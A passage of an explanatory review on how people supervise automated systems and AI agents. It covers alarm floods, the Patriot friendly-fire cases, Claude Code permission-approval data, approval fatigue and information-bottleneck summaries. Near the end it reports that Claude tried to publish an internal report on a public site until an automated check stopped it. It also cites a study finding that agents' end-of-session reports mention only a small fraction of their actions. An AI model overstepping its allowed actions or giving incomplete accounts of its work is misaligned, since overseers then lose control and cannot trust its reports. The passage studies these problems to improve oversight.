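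Half of the participants also saw a line of text explaining the highlighting. It gave the suspect's behaviour (hunting or shadowing them) and the number of its recent moves that fitted that behaviour. These participants trusted the program more (5.5 compared with 5.0 out of 7), but they were no more accurate, used about as many moves, and were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They accepted 74 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 68 percent among people without the explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

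One likely reason is that the text helped with a part of the task that people could already do. Once they had picked the right ship, they named the right behaviour 93 percent of the time, with or without the explanation. The hard part was choosing among six ships, and the highlighting already helped with that. The text gave the number of suspicious moves for only one ship, so people couldn't compare it with the others to see whether the program had picked the wrong one.

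It is also unclear how much of the text people read. When the text first appeared, people took 2.3 seconds over their next move, up from 1.7 seconds for the move before. Patton and colleagues take this as a sign that people processed the information. But their sample message has 15 words, which would take nearly four seconds to read at the earlier rate of four words per second. An average increase of 0.6 seconds is enough time to read two or three words, so many people probably skimmed the line or ignored it.

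People had no outside deadline, and the other ships moved only when the person did, so anyone could have stopped to read for a minute without missing anything. Each move changed the situation, but it didn't keep changing on its own, as it does with the six drones. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering the ships' earlier moves may have left people with too little working memory to use the explanation, which could happen even without time pressure.

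An explanation may help more when it deals with what makes the decision hard. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed faults in a spacecraft with the help of an AI agent, Daphne. They did worse when the cause was more uncertain, but more advanced explanations were especially effective at improving their performance in those scenarios. People choosing between two plausible faults need to know what distinguishes them, but can do without further reasons once the diagnosis is clear.

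The content of a message can matter even when the message is only a few words long. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with a simulated car that braked by itself and warned the driver just before it did. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the message more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

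Drivers did better with the reason even though it was the shorter of the two messages, so hearing more can't explain the difference. From the reason, they learned about something they might have to respond to, whereas they could already feel or see the car braking. Similarly, "fog in the south" might be more useful to drone 3's supervisor than a sentence describing a turn that is visible on the map.

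### What fits into a fixed amount of speaking time?

The clearest benefit in a task that kept moving came from an assistant that left out what people could work out for themselves. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people monitor four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed 24 numbers, six for each drone, including its battery level, altitude and distance. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds for about 15 seconds. In that time three or four of them reached a critical value, and people had to click on each one. Nothing lit up or changed colour, so they had to read the numbers or rely on a voice assistant.

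Before each scene, people read a briefing that covered either most of the problems to come or only a few. One group worked with an ordinary assistant, which described each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low") in the order the problems arose, and could only beep once it had used up its speaking time. The other group's assistant took the briefing into account. If a person already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, "battery low" was enough, and the assistant could use the time it saved on something else.

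| | Ordinary assistant | Assistant that used the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, after a briefing on most of them | 82% | 86% |
| Problems caught, after a briefing on few of them | 75% | 86% |
| Late problems that the assistant announced | 0% | 83% |
| Late problems caught | 47% | 90% |
| Scenes in which people found the assistant helpful | 84% | 93% |

The difference was significant after the thin briefings but not after the full ones. People who knew little in advance had the most to gain, as the slower builders did in Minecraft. But here the researchers controlled how much people knew, and each person worked under both conditions. This design gives much stronger evidence that prior knowledge changes the value of a message than comparing people who happen to be fast or slow.

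People coped well with the incomplete alerts. They found a problem that fitted the alert 95 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for complete alerts. An incomplete alert took 1.7 seconds to speak and a complete one 2.8 seconds. After an incomplete alert ended, people needed about 0.6 seconds longer to find the right number, because they had to work out which drone it referred to. They still clicked about half a second earlier, counting from the alert's first word, because the alert was shorter. They rated the task as no more demanding than the group that heard complete alerts did.

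When a short alert could refer to several problems, people often missed some of them. If an alert matched three critical numbers, they caught each number 73 percent of the time. Leaving out the drone's name therefore worked best when the person had good reason to expect a particular problem.

Brevity probably explains only part of the gain. Across the 20 scenes, the ordinary assistant gave 40 alerts and the second assistant gave 49, in almost the same total speaking time. The second assistant also chose different problems. It announced 94 percent of the problems missing from the briefings, compared with 38 percent for the ordinary assistant, and it saved time for late problems. As Das and colleagues point out, the assistants differed in what they announced, when and in how much detail, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

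The researchers' briefings determined what people had been told, so the assistant didn't have to guess what they knew, as a real agent often would. If an agent on a rescue mission guessed wrong, "battery low" could send the supervisor to the wrong drone. The alerts also told people only what was wrong, so it's unclear whether people could fill in the missing half of a reason as easily as the name of a drone.

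The group that caught more problems didn't understand the scene better afterwards. When Das and colleagues asked which numbers had become critical, both groups were about equally accurate. One participant described forgetting each problem as the next came up. In the Minecraft experiments, by contrast, the tree improved people's understanding but didn't help them build. A supervisor who has to hand over to a colleague may therefore need a different message from one who has to act in the next few seconds.

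### Why might an explanation make no difference?

When an explanation doesn't improve performance, people may have had too little time to read it, or it may have told them nothing useful. They may also have been able to manage without it. Finally, it may have helped by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. The three experiments in which at least some people gained nothing from explanations differ in which of these reasons is plausible:

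| Possible reason | Kitchen game | Minecraft house | Hostile ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Plausible, since the game never paused | Plausible, since reading interrupted building | Unlikely, since the ships waited |
| Content of little use | Likely, since the agent often changed its plan | Plausible for experts | Likely, since it covered the easy part |
| No need for help | Plausible for experienced players | Likely for experts | Only for naming the behaviour |
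| Too few people | Likely | Possible for the tree | Possible for a modest effect |

Fernandes and Sardinha calculate that their experiment could reliably detect only differences in performance of about 0.86 standard deviations or more. They found a difference in scores of 0.51 standard deviations. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation with the usual reliability, they would have needed about 64 people in each of two groups. Players with explanations had the lower scores, so a larger sample wouldn't necessarily have shown a benefit and might have confirmed that the messages got in their way.

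The radar experiment had 126 participants and found a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, so a true effect much above half a standard deviation is unlikely. A modest benefit remains possible, and it could matter in a job where each missed ship has serious consequences. But designers can rule out a gain from this kind of text as large as the one from the highlighting.

The Minecraft experts' results need a different explanation, because their performance got worse. Useless content wouldn't have slowed them down if they had ignored it, so they must have spent time or attention on it, or changed how they worked. Eye tracking could distinguish these possibilities by showing whether the slowest experts looked at the display the most. It could also show how many kitchen players never looked at the text. Averaging those players with the ones who read it may hide a real effect on the readers.

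When people can manage without help, it can also be hard to see that time limits how much they can read. Experienced players may ignore a message because they don't need it, so its length doesn't affect their scores. If the agent does something unexpected, they may need the message but have no time to read it. An experiment in which the agent always behaves predictably can't detect this.

### Varying the message and the deadline separately

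To find out whether time is the limit, researchers would have to vary the length of an explanation and the time available independently. The supervisor who reads four words per second and spends half the time on other work gives a simple example. With two lengths and two deadlines, the time ratios for reading alone are:

| | 10 seconds to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 20-word explanation | 5 / 5 = 1 | 5 / 15 = 0.33 |
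| 60-word explanation | 15 / 5 = 3 | 15 / 15 = 1 |

If lack of time is the problem, the long explanation should do worst with the short deadline and improve with the long one. If the content is useless, more time won't help. Hendy, Liao and Milgram's model also predicts that people will feel about equally rushed reading 20 words in 10 seconds and 60 words in 30, because the time needed equals the time available in both cases.

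Researchers could test whether the content of an explanation matters by replacing the reason with another fact of the same length, such as the drone's altitude instead of the fog. To test whether people need help at all, they could brief half the participants in advance, as Das and colleagues did. The explanation should then help the briefed participants less, because they already know the reason. These comparisons require many participants because a change in the benefit between conditions is harder to detect than the benefit itself.

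None of the dynamic experiments described here varied the amount of explanation and the time available independently. Das and colleagues came close by holding total speaking time almost constant, but they changed the choice, timing and detail of the alerts together. Paleja and colleagues compared a phrase with a tree, which differ in form as well as amount, and they list explanation size as something still to test. Comparing trees with two, four or eight possible results would vary the amount of explanation while keeping its form the same. The Australian researchers who gave some people only 12 seconds to choose a vehicle varied both time pressure and transparency, but their fuller display added new kinds of information as well as more of it.

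Giving people more time to read in a moving task requires slowing the pace of events as well as extending the deadline, because new problems can arrive during the extra seconds. In the drone-monitoring task, for example, the numbers could change every 4.5 seconds instead of every 2.25, with the same problems in the same order and the same alerts from the assistant. People would then have twice as long for each problem.

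## What happens when agents at work produce more than people can follow?

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the pace of events. Nobody sets it in a refinery or a software company, where people can have far more to follow than researchers would create in a laboratory. Evidence from real work also has weaknesses. Investigators can reconstruct an accident in detail, but they study only the times when work went badly. Usage logs cover huge numbers of decisions, but they don't record what people understood when they made them.

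### Alarm floods in control rooms

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than control-room operators can deal with them. One of the best-known happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm upset the plant that morning, and operators tried to steady it for about five hours before an explosion. According to *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (Britain's Health and Safety Executive, 1997), two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or one every 4.8 seconds per operator if they shared them equally.

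The underlying fault was simply that a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel it couldn't leave. The operators might have noticed by comparing the vessel's inflow and outflow, but their screens had no overview of the process. The designers had also given 87 percent of the alarms high priority, so the important ones looked like the rest.

Two documents now set limits for such systems. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of companies that use engineering equipment. ISA-18.2 is a standard first published in 2009 by the International Society of Automation.

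| Situation | Alarms per operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running (EEMUA 191) | More than 1 per minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| | 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset (EEMUA 191) | More than 100 | Excessive; operators will probably stop using the alarms |
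| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Fewer than 10 | Manageable, unless several need a complex response |
| Any 10 minutes (ISA-18.2) | 10 or more | An alarm flood, which should occupy less than 1 percent of the time |

The Milford Haven operators each faced about 125 alarms per ten minutes, over twelve times the rate at which a flood begins.

These limits are far below the rate at which people can read alarms. An alarm of a few words takes seconds to read, yet the guide calls one every two minutes too demanding. Operators spend the rest of the time finding the cause, choosing a response and checking that it worked. The limits come mostly from experience in plants, so they are better evidence of where trouble starts than of how much a person can process.

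### One minute to check a Patriot's classification

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was flying straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification signal and got no answer, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. They couldn't easily compare the track with the wider picture of the airspace,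 because the unit's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

The crew had a minute, which is plenty of time to read one symbol, so reading faster would not have prevented the mistake. They lacked the information that could have contradicted the symbol, and a minute was too short to get it from elsewhere. A time ratio that counted only what was on the screen would have been well below 1.

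The crew also had reason to trust what the screen showed. The US Defense Science Board's report on the Patriot's performance (2005) found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. This makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A missile symbol on the screen would then have deserved much less trust than the error rate of one in 10,000 suggests.

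### How much do AI agents do between checks?

AI agents that write software or handle documents seldom give people a one-minute deadline, but they produce far more to read. The best first-hand figures come from a study that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published in December 2025. It covered the company's own staff, including their sessions with Claude Code, its agent for writing software. From February to August 2025, the agent's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 actions per session to 21.2, while the number of messages people sent it fell from 6.2 per session to 4.1.

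Most stretches of unattended work are still short. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) describes a later study of Claude Code's users, in which the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time. But the longest stretches grew quickly. Anthropic reported that between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Agents in general also change more things than they used to. According to Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026), tools for taking action, such as editing files or moving money, rose from 27 percent of agents' tools in use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026.

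By August 2026, agents at Anthropic that worked under an employee's direction were putting in six times as many hours as the employees, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives the ratio in the company's research groups as 19 to 1. Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results, which give these time ratios for a 40-hour week:

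| Employees | Hours to read a week's output | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 0.3 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 0.65 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 1.08 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 10.6 |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer couldn't read it all even without sleeping. One who read for four hours a week would get through less than 1 percent of it.

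The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words per minute, which is normal for prose but probably too fast for code, and it leaves no time to judge what the words mean. But nobody needs to read everything an agent writes, since intermediate notes and repeated test results add little that a person needs to understand. Engineers can't read everything, which by this estimate would take 424 hours, but they may still be able to know enough.

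### Why the waiting time is hard to interpret

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Anthropic's sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck.

Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that a measure based on clock time counts someone going home for the night as a bottleneck. An agent that works for 4.8 hours of an eight-hour workday and then waits until the next morning is idle for 80 percent of the 24 hours but only 40 percent of the workday. If Anthropic's figure includes nights and weekends, it overstates the human limit by an amount that depends on how many sessions people leave open.

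The waiting share also depends on how many agents people start. Someone who opens ten sessions and attends to each in turn will keep most of them waiting, even if they understand every one perfectly. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost the business very little, but someone could die if a robot sits idle during a search for survivors.

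Employees have responded by managing the agents more. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the share of interactive sessions spent on such "meta-work" rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. This work includes writing instructions for several agents at once and setting up one agent to sort the others' requests. Sorting is necessary because the agents are bad at conveying urgency. One engineer compared them to children who report an unopened juice box with as much alarm as a bleeding finger. The refinery's operators had the same problem because nearly all their alarms had high priority.

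### How carefully do people approve an agent's actions?

Before Claude Code runs a command that could do harm, it can ask the user for permission. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing most requests with an automated check. By June 2026, about half the users of the command-line version had written rules to approve certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

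People may be reading commands carefully even if they approve 97 percent of them, because a perfect reviewer would have the same approval rate if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless. To find out how well reviewers check, someone has to plant a command that they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid software testers would refuse a dangerous permission request. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

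These results may make people look more careless than they are at work. The testers used a practice environment set up for the study, so they had nothing to lose if a file was ruined. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and may have concentrated on finishing the coding task. The drop from 17 to 5 percent may not be due to fatigue alone, because testers who click quickly get through more requests, so the group with 50 or more may have contained more careless people from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells the automated check. Still, even if people caught three times as many of these commands when their own files were at risk, they would miss more than half.

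The agent waits until the user answers, so lack of time in the strict sense can't be the reason. A user who gets 200 requests in a day and needs 15 seconds to read and judge each one would spend 50 minutes on them, which is tedious but possible. Anthropic didn't publish how long users or testers looked at each request, so these figures don't separate the people who read the dangerous command and misjudged it from those who never read it.

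Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than flaws in the plan. But a plan is also easier to judge than a request to run one command in the middle of a task. A plan comes before the work and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. To judge the command, the user may have to work out what the agent was doing and why.

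Users seem to check agents differently as they gain experience. In the study that The Decoder describes, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They may have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of approving each step. It isn't known whether they catch more mistakes this way.

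### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of today's agents makes the people who are supposed to control them less able to do so. While pursuing their own goals, users have to authorise each step, foresee its side effects and remember the agent's plan. Most requests are routine, so people come to answer them by habit, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The habit is hard to break when a request does deserve thought. Over months, people who leave the work to agents also get out of practice and lose the ability to spot mistakes.

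The last step goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases but takes away the daily work that prepared them for those cases. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident-sounding agents, which will be harder to check.

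The evidence for these steps varies. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with people checking less carefully as a session goes on. The evidence for long-term loss of skill comes from research on other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and studies of chatbot use, such as one that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. The feedback loop has been proposed only as a hypothesis.

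Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough to agents that keep changing. The shift among experienced users suggests that people do adapt in some way, but adapting to save effort may or may not preserve the quality of their checks.

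Security operations centres, where analysts review automated warnings of possible attacks on a computer network, have had a similar problem for longer. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts per day, couldn't deal with 67 percent of them, and considered 83 percent to be false alarms. Analysts learn which types of alert are almost always harmless, so they don't skip alerts at random. If they did, about 500 real warnings would go unanswered each day. The survey also came from Vectra AI, which sells software for this problem, and it recorded what analysts estimated, not what they did.

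Conklin and colleagues describe how this learning can go wrong on a submarine, where one technician may have to watch for intrusions on a network of nearly a thousand devices. Some alerts come from faults the crew can't fix at sea, and some never clear. A warning of a hidden intruder appears in the same list as a notice about old printer software. The technician reasonably concludes that the list is mostly noise, stops looking at it, and misses the warning about the intruder.

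### Boredom and misplaced trust

People also check poorly when they have plenty of time and little to read. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved one step per second and report the rare times it moved two. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. The task gave them very little to process, so the decline came from the monotony.

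Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Dangerous commands are presumably rarer than one in a hundred in ordinary use.

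Misplaced trust is a separate problem, because a person who expects an agent to be right may have the time and energy to check it but see no reason to. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed about 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33 percent when it stayed constant. When watching the engines was their only task, they noticed nearly all of the failures. Trust therefore did the most harm when people were also busy, which makes it hard to separate from overload in practice.

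The causes call for different remedies:

| Cause | Sign in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too much to take in | Checks improve when requests are fewer or people have longer | Less to read, or more time |
| Boredom | Checks get worse over a shift even when little happens | Breaks, rotation, more varied work |
| Misplaced trust | Checks get worse after a long run without errors, and improve after people see one | Experience of the agent's mistakes |

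A remedy for one problem can make another worse. If an agent asks for approval only once a week, its user won't be overloaded but may forget what a bad request looks like.

In Anthropic's experiment, the drop over a session could reflect boredom or trust, since fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next will be harmless too. But 83 percent of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session also let it through, before boredom or trust had much time to build. They may have trusted the agent from the start, cared little about a practice project, or failed to recognise the danger. Reducing the number of requests would not address any of these problems. The Patriot crew's training suggests trust was the cause there, while the number of alarms at Milford Haven suggests overload. For security analysts, Conklin and colleagues distinguish trusting a system too much from the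 opposite failure, learning to ignore it after repeated false alarms.

### Can people check only outcomes and exceptions?

Perhaps users don't need to approve every action their agents take, just as managers don't approve everything their staff do. On this view, a person should check whether the finished work is right, and look at individual actions only when something unusual or dangerous comes up. The 424 hours of reading would then be no more of a problem than a manager being unable to read every email in a company.

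Srikumar and Nguyen propose a version of this for businesses. A bank would monitor an agent that checks loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings, and would record only meaningful steps. They point out that network engineers stopped inspecting all traffic long ago and log perhaps one data packet in a thousand. Conklin and colleagues suggest giving each case one of four grades of review: the software handles it, a person checks the riskiest step, a person checks everything, or it goes to outside experts. The grade would depend on the risk and how busy the person is. They haven't tested the idea with operators.

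Checking outcomes works when the result shows whether the work was right and people can reverse it if it wasn't. Software tests catch some errors, and keeping earlier versions of files lets people undo some changes. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff that supports this argument. Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. If the upload had gone through, someone who checked only the outcome would have seen that the report was correct and had been uploaded.

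Checking by exception needs a filter that picks out the right exceptions. In Anthropic's comparison, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Suppose a team's agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which 5 are dangerous, and a filter catches dangerous actions at that same rate but also flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. People then have about 24 actions to review instead of 1,000. Four or five of those are dangerous, so reviewers see real problems often enough to stay alert. But about one dangerous action gets through unreviewed every two days.

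Random checks would reveal this slowly. If the team also examined 50 of the unflagged actions each day, it would find a dangerous one about every five weeks. Planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, tests both the filter and the reviewers much faster, but it works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. The results can also show which reviewers need a break or more training, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such monitoring as surveillance.

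With checking by exception, people have to understand an agent less often, but they may have to take in more each time. Someone who has not followed an agent's last 300 actions has to reconstruct the relevant ones before judging the 301st. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that referring a decision to someone is useless if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it.

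The extra output also changes who needs to know what. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. An auditor can take a day over a log that a monitor would have to grasp in seconds, so moving a check from monitoring to auditing lowers the ratio of time needed to time available without shortening the log. This is safe for a draft contract that nobody has sent. An audit comes too late for a deleted database or a launched missile, so someone or something has to check those actions before they happen.

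## Can an explanation be shortened without losing what matters?

A shorter message helps only if it keeps what a person needs for their decision, whether they have a day to audit an agent or twelve seconds to stop it. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed a mathematical way to choose what to keep. In the paper's example, a transcript of speech contains far less information than a sound recording, yet it loses nothing for a reader who wants only the words. The same transcript may be useless to someone who wants to know who was speaking. The designer of a summary therefore has to decide what it is for before choosing what to keep.

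### How the information bottleneck works

The method starts with the full details, X, and whatever a person needs to predict from them, Y. It then looks for the summary, Z, that gives the highest value of:

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

The letter I stands for mutual information, which is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. I(Y;Z) is the summary's informativeness, or how much it reveals about what the person needs to predict. I(X;Z) is its complexity, or how much of the original detail it keeps. The number β sets the price of each bit of detail. At zero, detail costs nothing, and a larger β favours coarser summaries. (Tishby and colleagues attached β to the other term, so in their version a larger β gives more detail.)

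Suppose drone 3 has to land, and its software sorts the ground below into 16 equally likely terrain types. Naming the type takes 4 bits. The software also gives each type a reward, a score from 0 to 3 for how suitable it is for landing, with four types at each level. If the supervisor only needs to know the reward, X is the terrain type and Y is the reward. These are some possible summaries:

| Summary | Complexity, in bits | Informativeness, in bits | Score if β = 0.5 | Average squared error |
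|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 types | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four groups, one for each reward | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two groups: rewards 0 and 1, rewards 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two groups: rewards 0 and 3, rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| One group for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

The last column shows the squared difference between the supervisor's best guess at the reward and the true reward, averaged over all 16 types. Sorting the types into four groups that match the rewards halves the message from 4 bits to 2 and loses nothing the supervisor needs. Using two groups shortens it to 1 bit, but the supervisor can no longer guess the reward exactly. If the supervisor learns only that the reward is 2 or 3, the best guess is 2.5, which is always off by half a level.

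Informativeness doesn't measure how bad an error is. Grouping neighbouring levels keeps 1 bit about the reward, and so does grouping the worst terrain with the best. But in the second case both groups have an average reward of 1.5, so the supervisor's best guess is no better than it would be without a summary. Researchers therefore sometimes measure distortion instead, which is the error in predicting Y from the summary (last column).

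Adjusting β can't produce the two-group summary in this example. Four groups score 2 − 2β and two groups score half that, 1 − β, so four groups score higher whenever β is below 1. At 1 they tie, and above 1 the best choice is to say nothing. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that this problem arises whenever the details completely determine what the person needs to predict. A designer with room for only 1 bit has to set that limit directly and look for the most informative summary within it.

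Even then, an absurd design can be mathematically optimal. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that random mixtures of two very simple summaries do as well as any other summary. In the terrain example, a display could show the exact reward at random half the time and otherwise go blank. It would convey 1 bit on average, as much as the two sensible groups, but its average squared error would be 0.625 instead of 0.25.

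### Do people find simpler summaries easier?

In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tested the predictions that people would report more workload as a summary's complexity rose and understand less as its distortion rose. The summaries explained a reward function, the rule that scores each situation for an agent and so determines what it tries to do.

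In the first experiment, the agent moved through a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. In one version, the reward was highest at one square and fell steadily with distance from it. In the other, the rewards were random. People saw a coloured map that divided the grid into one to eight regions and gave a single reward for each.

The second experiment used 122 colours, each with a reward that depended on how much blue it contained. In one version the reward rose smoothly with the amount of blue, and in the other it jumped up and down. The map grouped the colours on a chart, and people then had to plan a route through a separate grid of coloured samples.

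A finer map normally has lower distortion, so Sanneman and colleagues needed to vary complexity and distortion separately. They made some maps that grouped squares by row or column, or colours by the amount of red. These maps could be as complex as the good ones but gave little information about the reward.

Fifty-one people completed the grid survey and 47 the colour survey, all recruits from an online platform. After exclusions for failed attention checks or missing answers, 45 remained in each. Everyone saw two maps, one for each version of the rewards, and did three things with each map:

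- They ranked squares or colours by importance. The score was the overlap between their ranking and the true one, compared pair by pair.
- They chose the best route from start to goal. The score was 1 for the best possible route and 0 for the worst.
- They rated their workload on the NASA questionnaire.

The correlations below run from −1 to 1, and zero means no consistent relationship:

| Rewards | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and route score | Complexity and workload |
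|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, jumping | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

In all four cases, people ranked the squares and colours less accurately when distortion was higher. The link between complexity and workload was weaker and was significant in only one case. It became significant in both experiments when Sanneman and colleagues combined the two versions and accounted for some people giving higher ratings than others.

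The route measure failed in the colour experiment, even in the combined analysis. Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some people found the best route by luck, even with a map that had no useful information. The map also showed the colour chart, not the grid of samples, so people had to look up each sample's colour before they could plan a route. In the grid experiment, the map covered the same squares as the route. A summary with the right information may therefore not help much if people have to translate it before they can act.

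The very high correlations for ranking are less impressive than they look, because people could see the map while they ranked the squares. A map with low distortion already contains a nearly correct ranking, so anyone who read it properly would score well. The result shows that people can read such maps, but choosing a route is closer to what a supervisor has to do with an explanation.

Sanneman and colleagues propose that a designer could start from the highest workload a user can accept, find the corresponding complexity, and choose the summary with the least distortion at that complexity. But with correlations of 0.18 to 0.53, complexity only roughly predicts how much work a map will be for a particular person.

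### What could go wrong in a real task?

Participants in these experiments had no deadline and nothing else to attend to. The grid survey took 19.5 minutes on average and the colour survey 28. The experiments therefore don't show how many regions a supervisor could take in within twelve seconds while watching five other drones. Sanneman and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew the true reward function, which designers of real agents may not, and that their exact method of calculating the groups would become slow for large problems.

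A designer must also know in advance what the supervisor will need to predict. In the landing example, the four groups keep all the information about how suitable the ground is. But if the supervisor later has to send a rescue team to the drone on foot, solid rock and a flat roof may belong in different groups. The four-group summary can't separate them because it omits the terrain type.

One way to reduce this risk is to write each summary for a single decision. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) describes summaries of an agent's general behaviour designed to help a person decide whether and when to stop the agent and take over. The first user tests were promising, but some results suggested that people had quite different ideas of how the agent behaves and how a person should best drive.

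The most serious danger is that a summary leaves out the sign of a fault. Suppose drone 3's software mistakes a frozen lake for a car park and gives it a reward of 3. A supervisor who sees "car park" in the middle of an empty valley may become suspicious, but "reward 3" alone gives no reason to. By the information bottleneck's measure, the shorter message has lost nothing, since it reports the reward exactly as calculated. But the 2 bits it left out would have shown that the software had the terrain wrong.

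### How accurate are AI agents' reports on their own work?

AI agents that write software usually finish by writing a short report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real working sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model's list of the types of action taken, inferred from the report alone, overlapped little with the log, scoring 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

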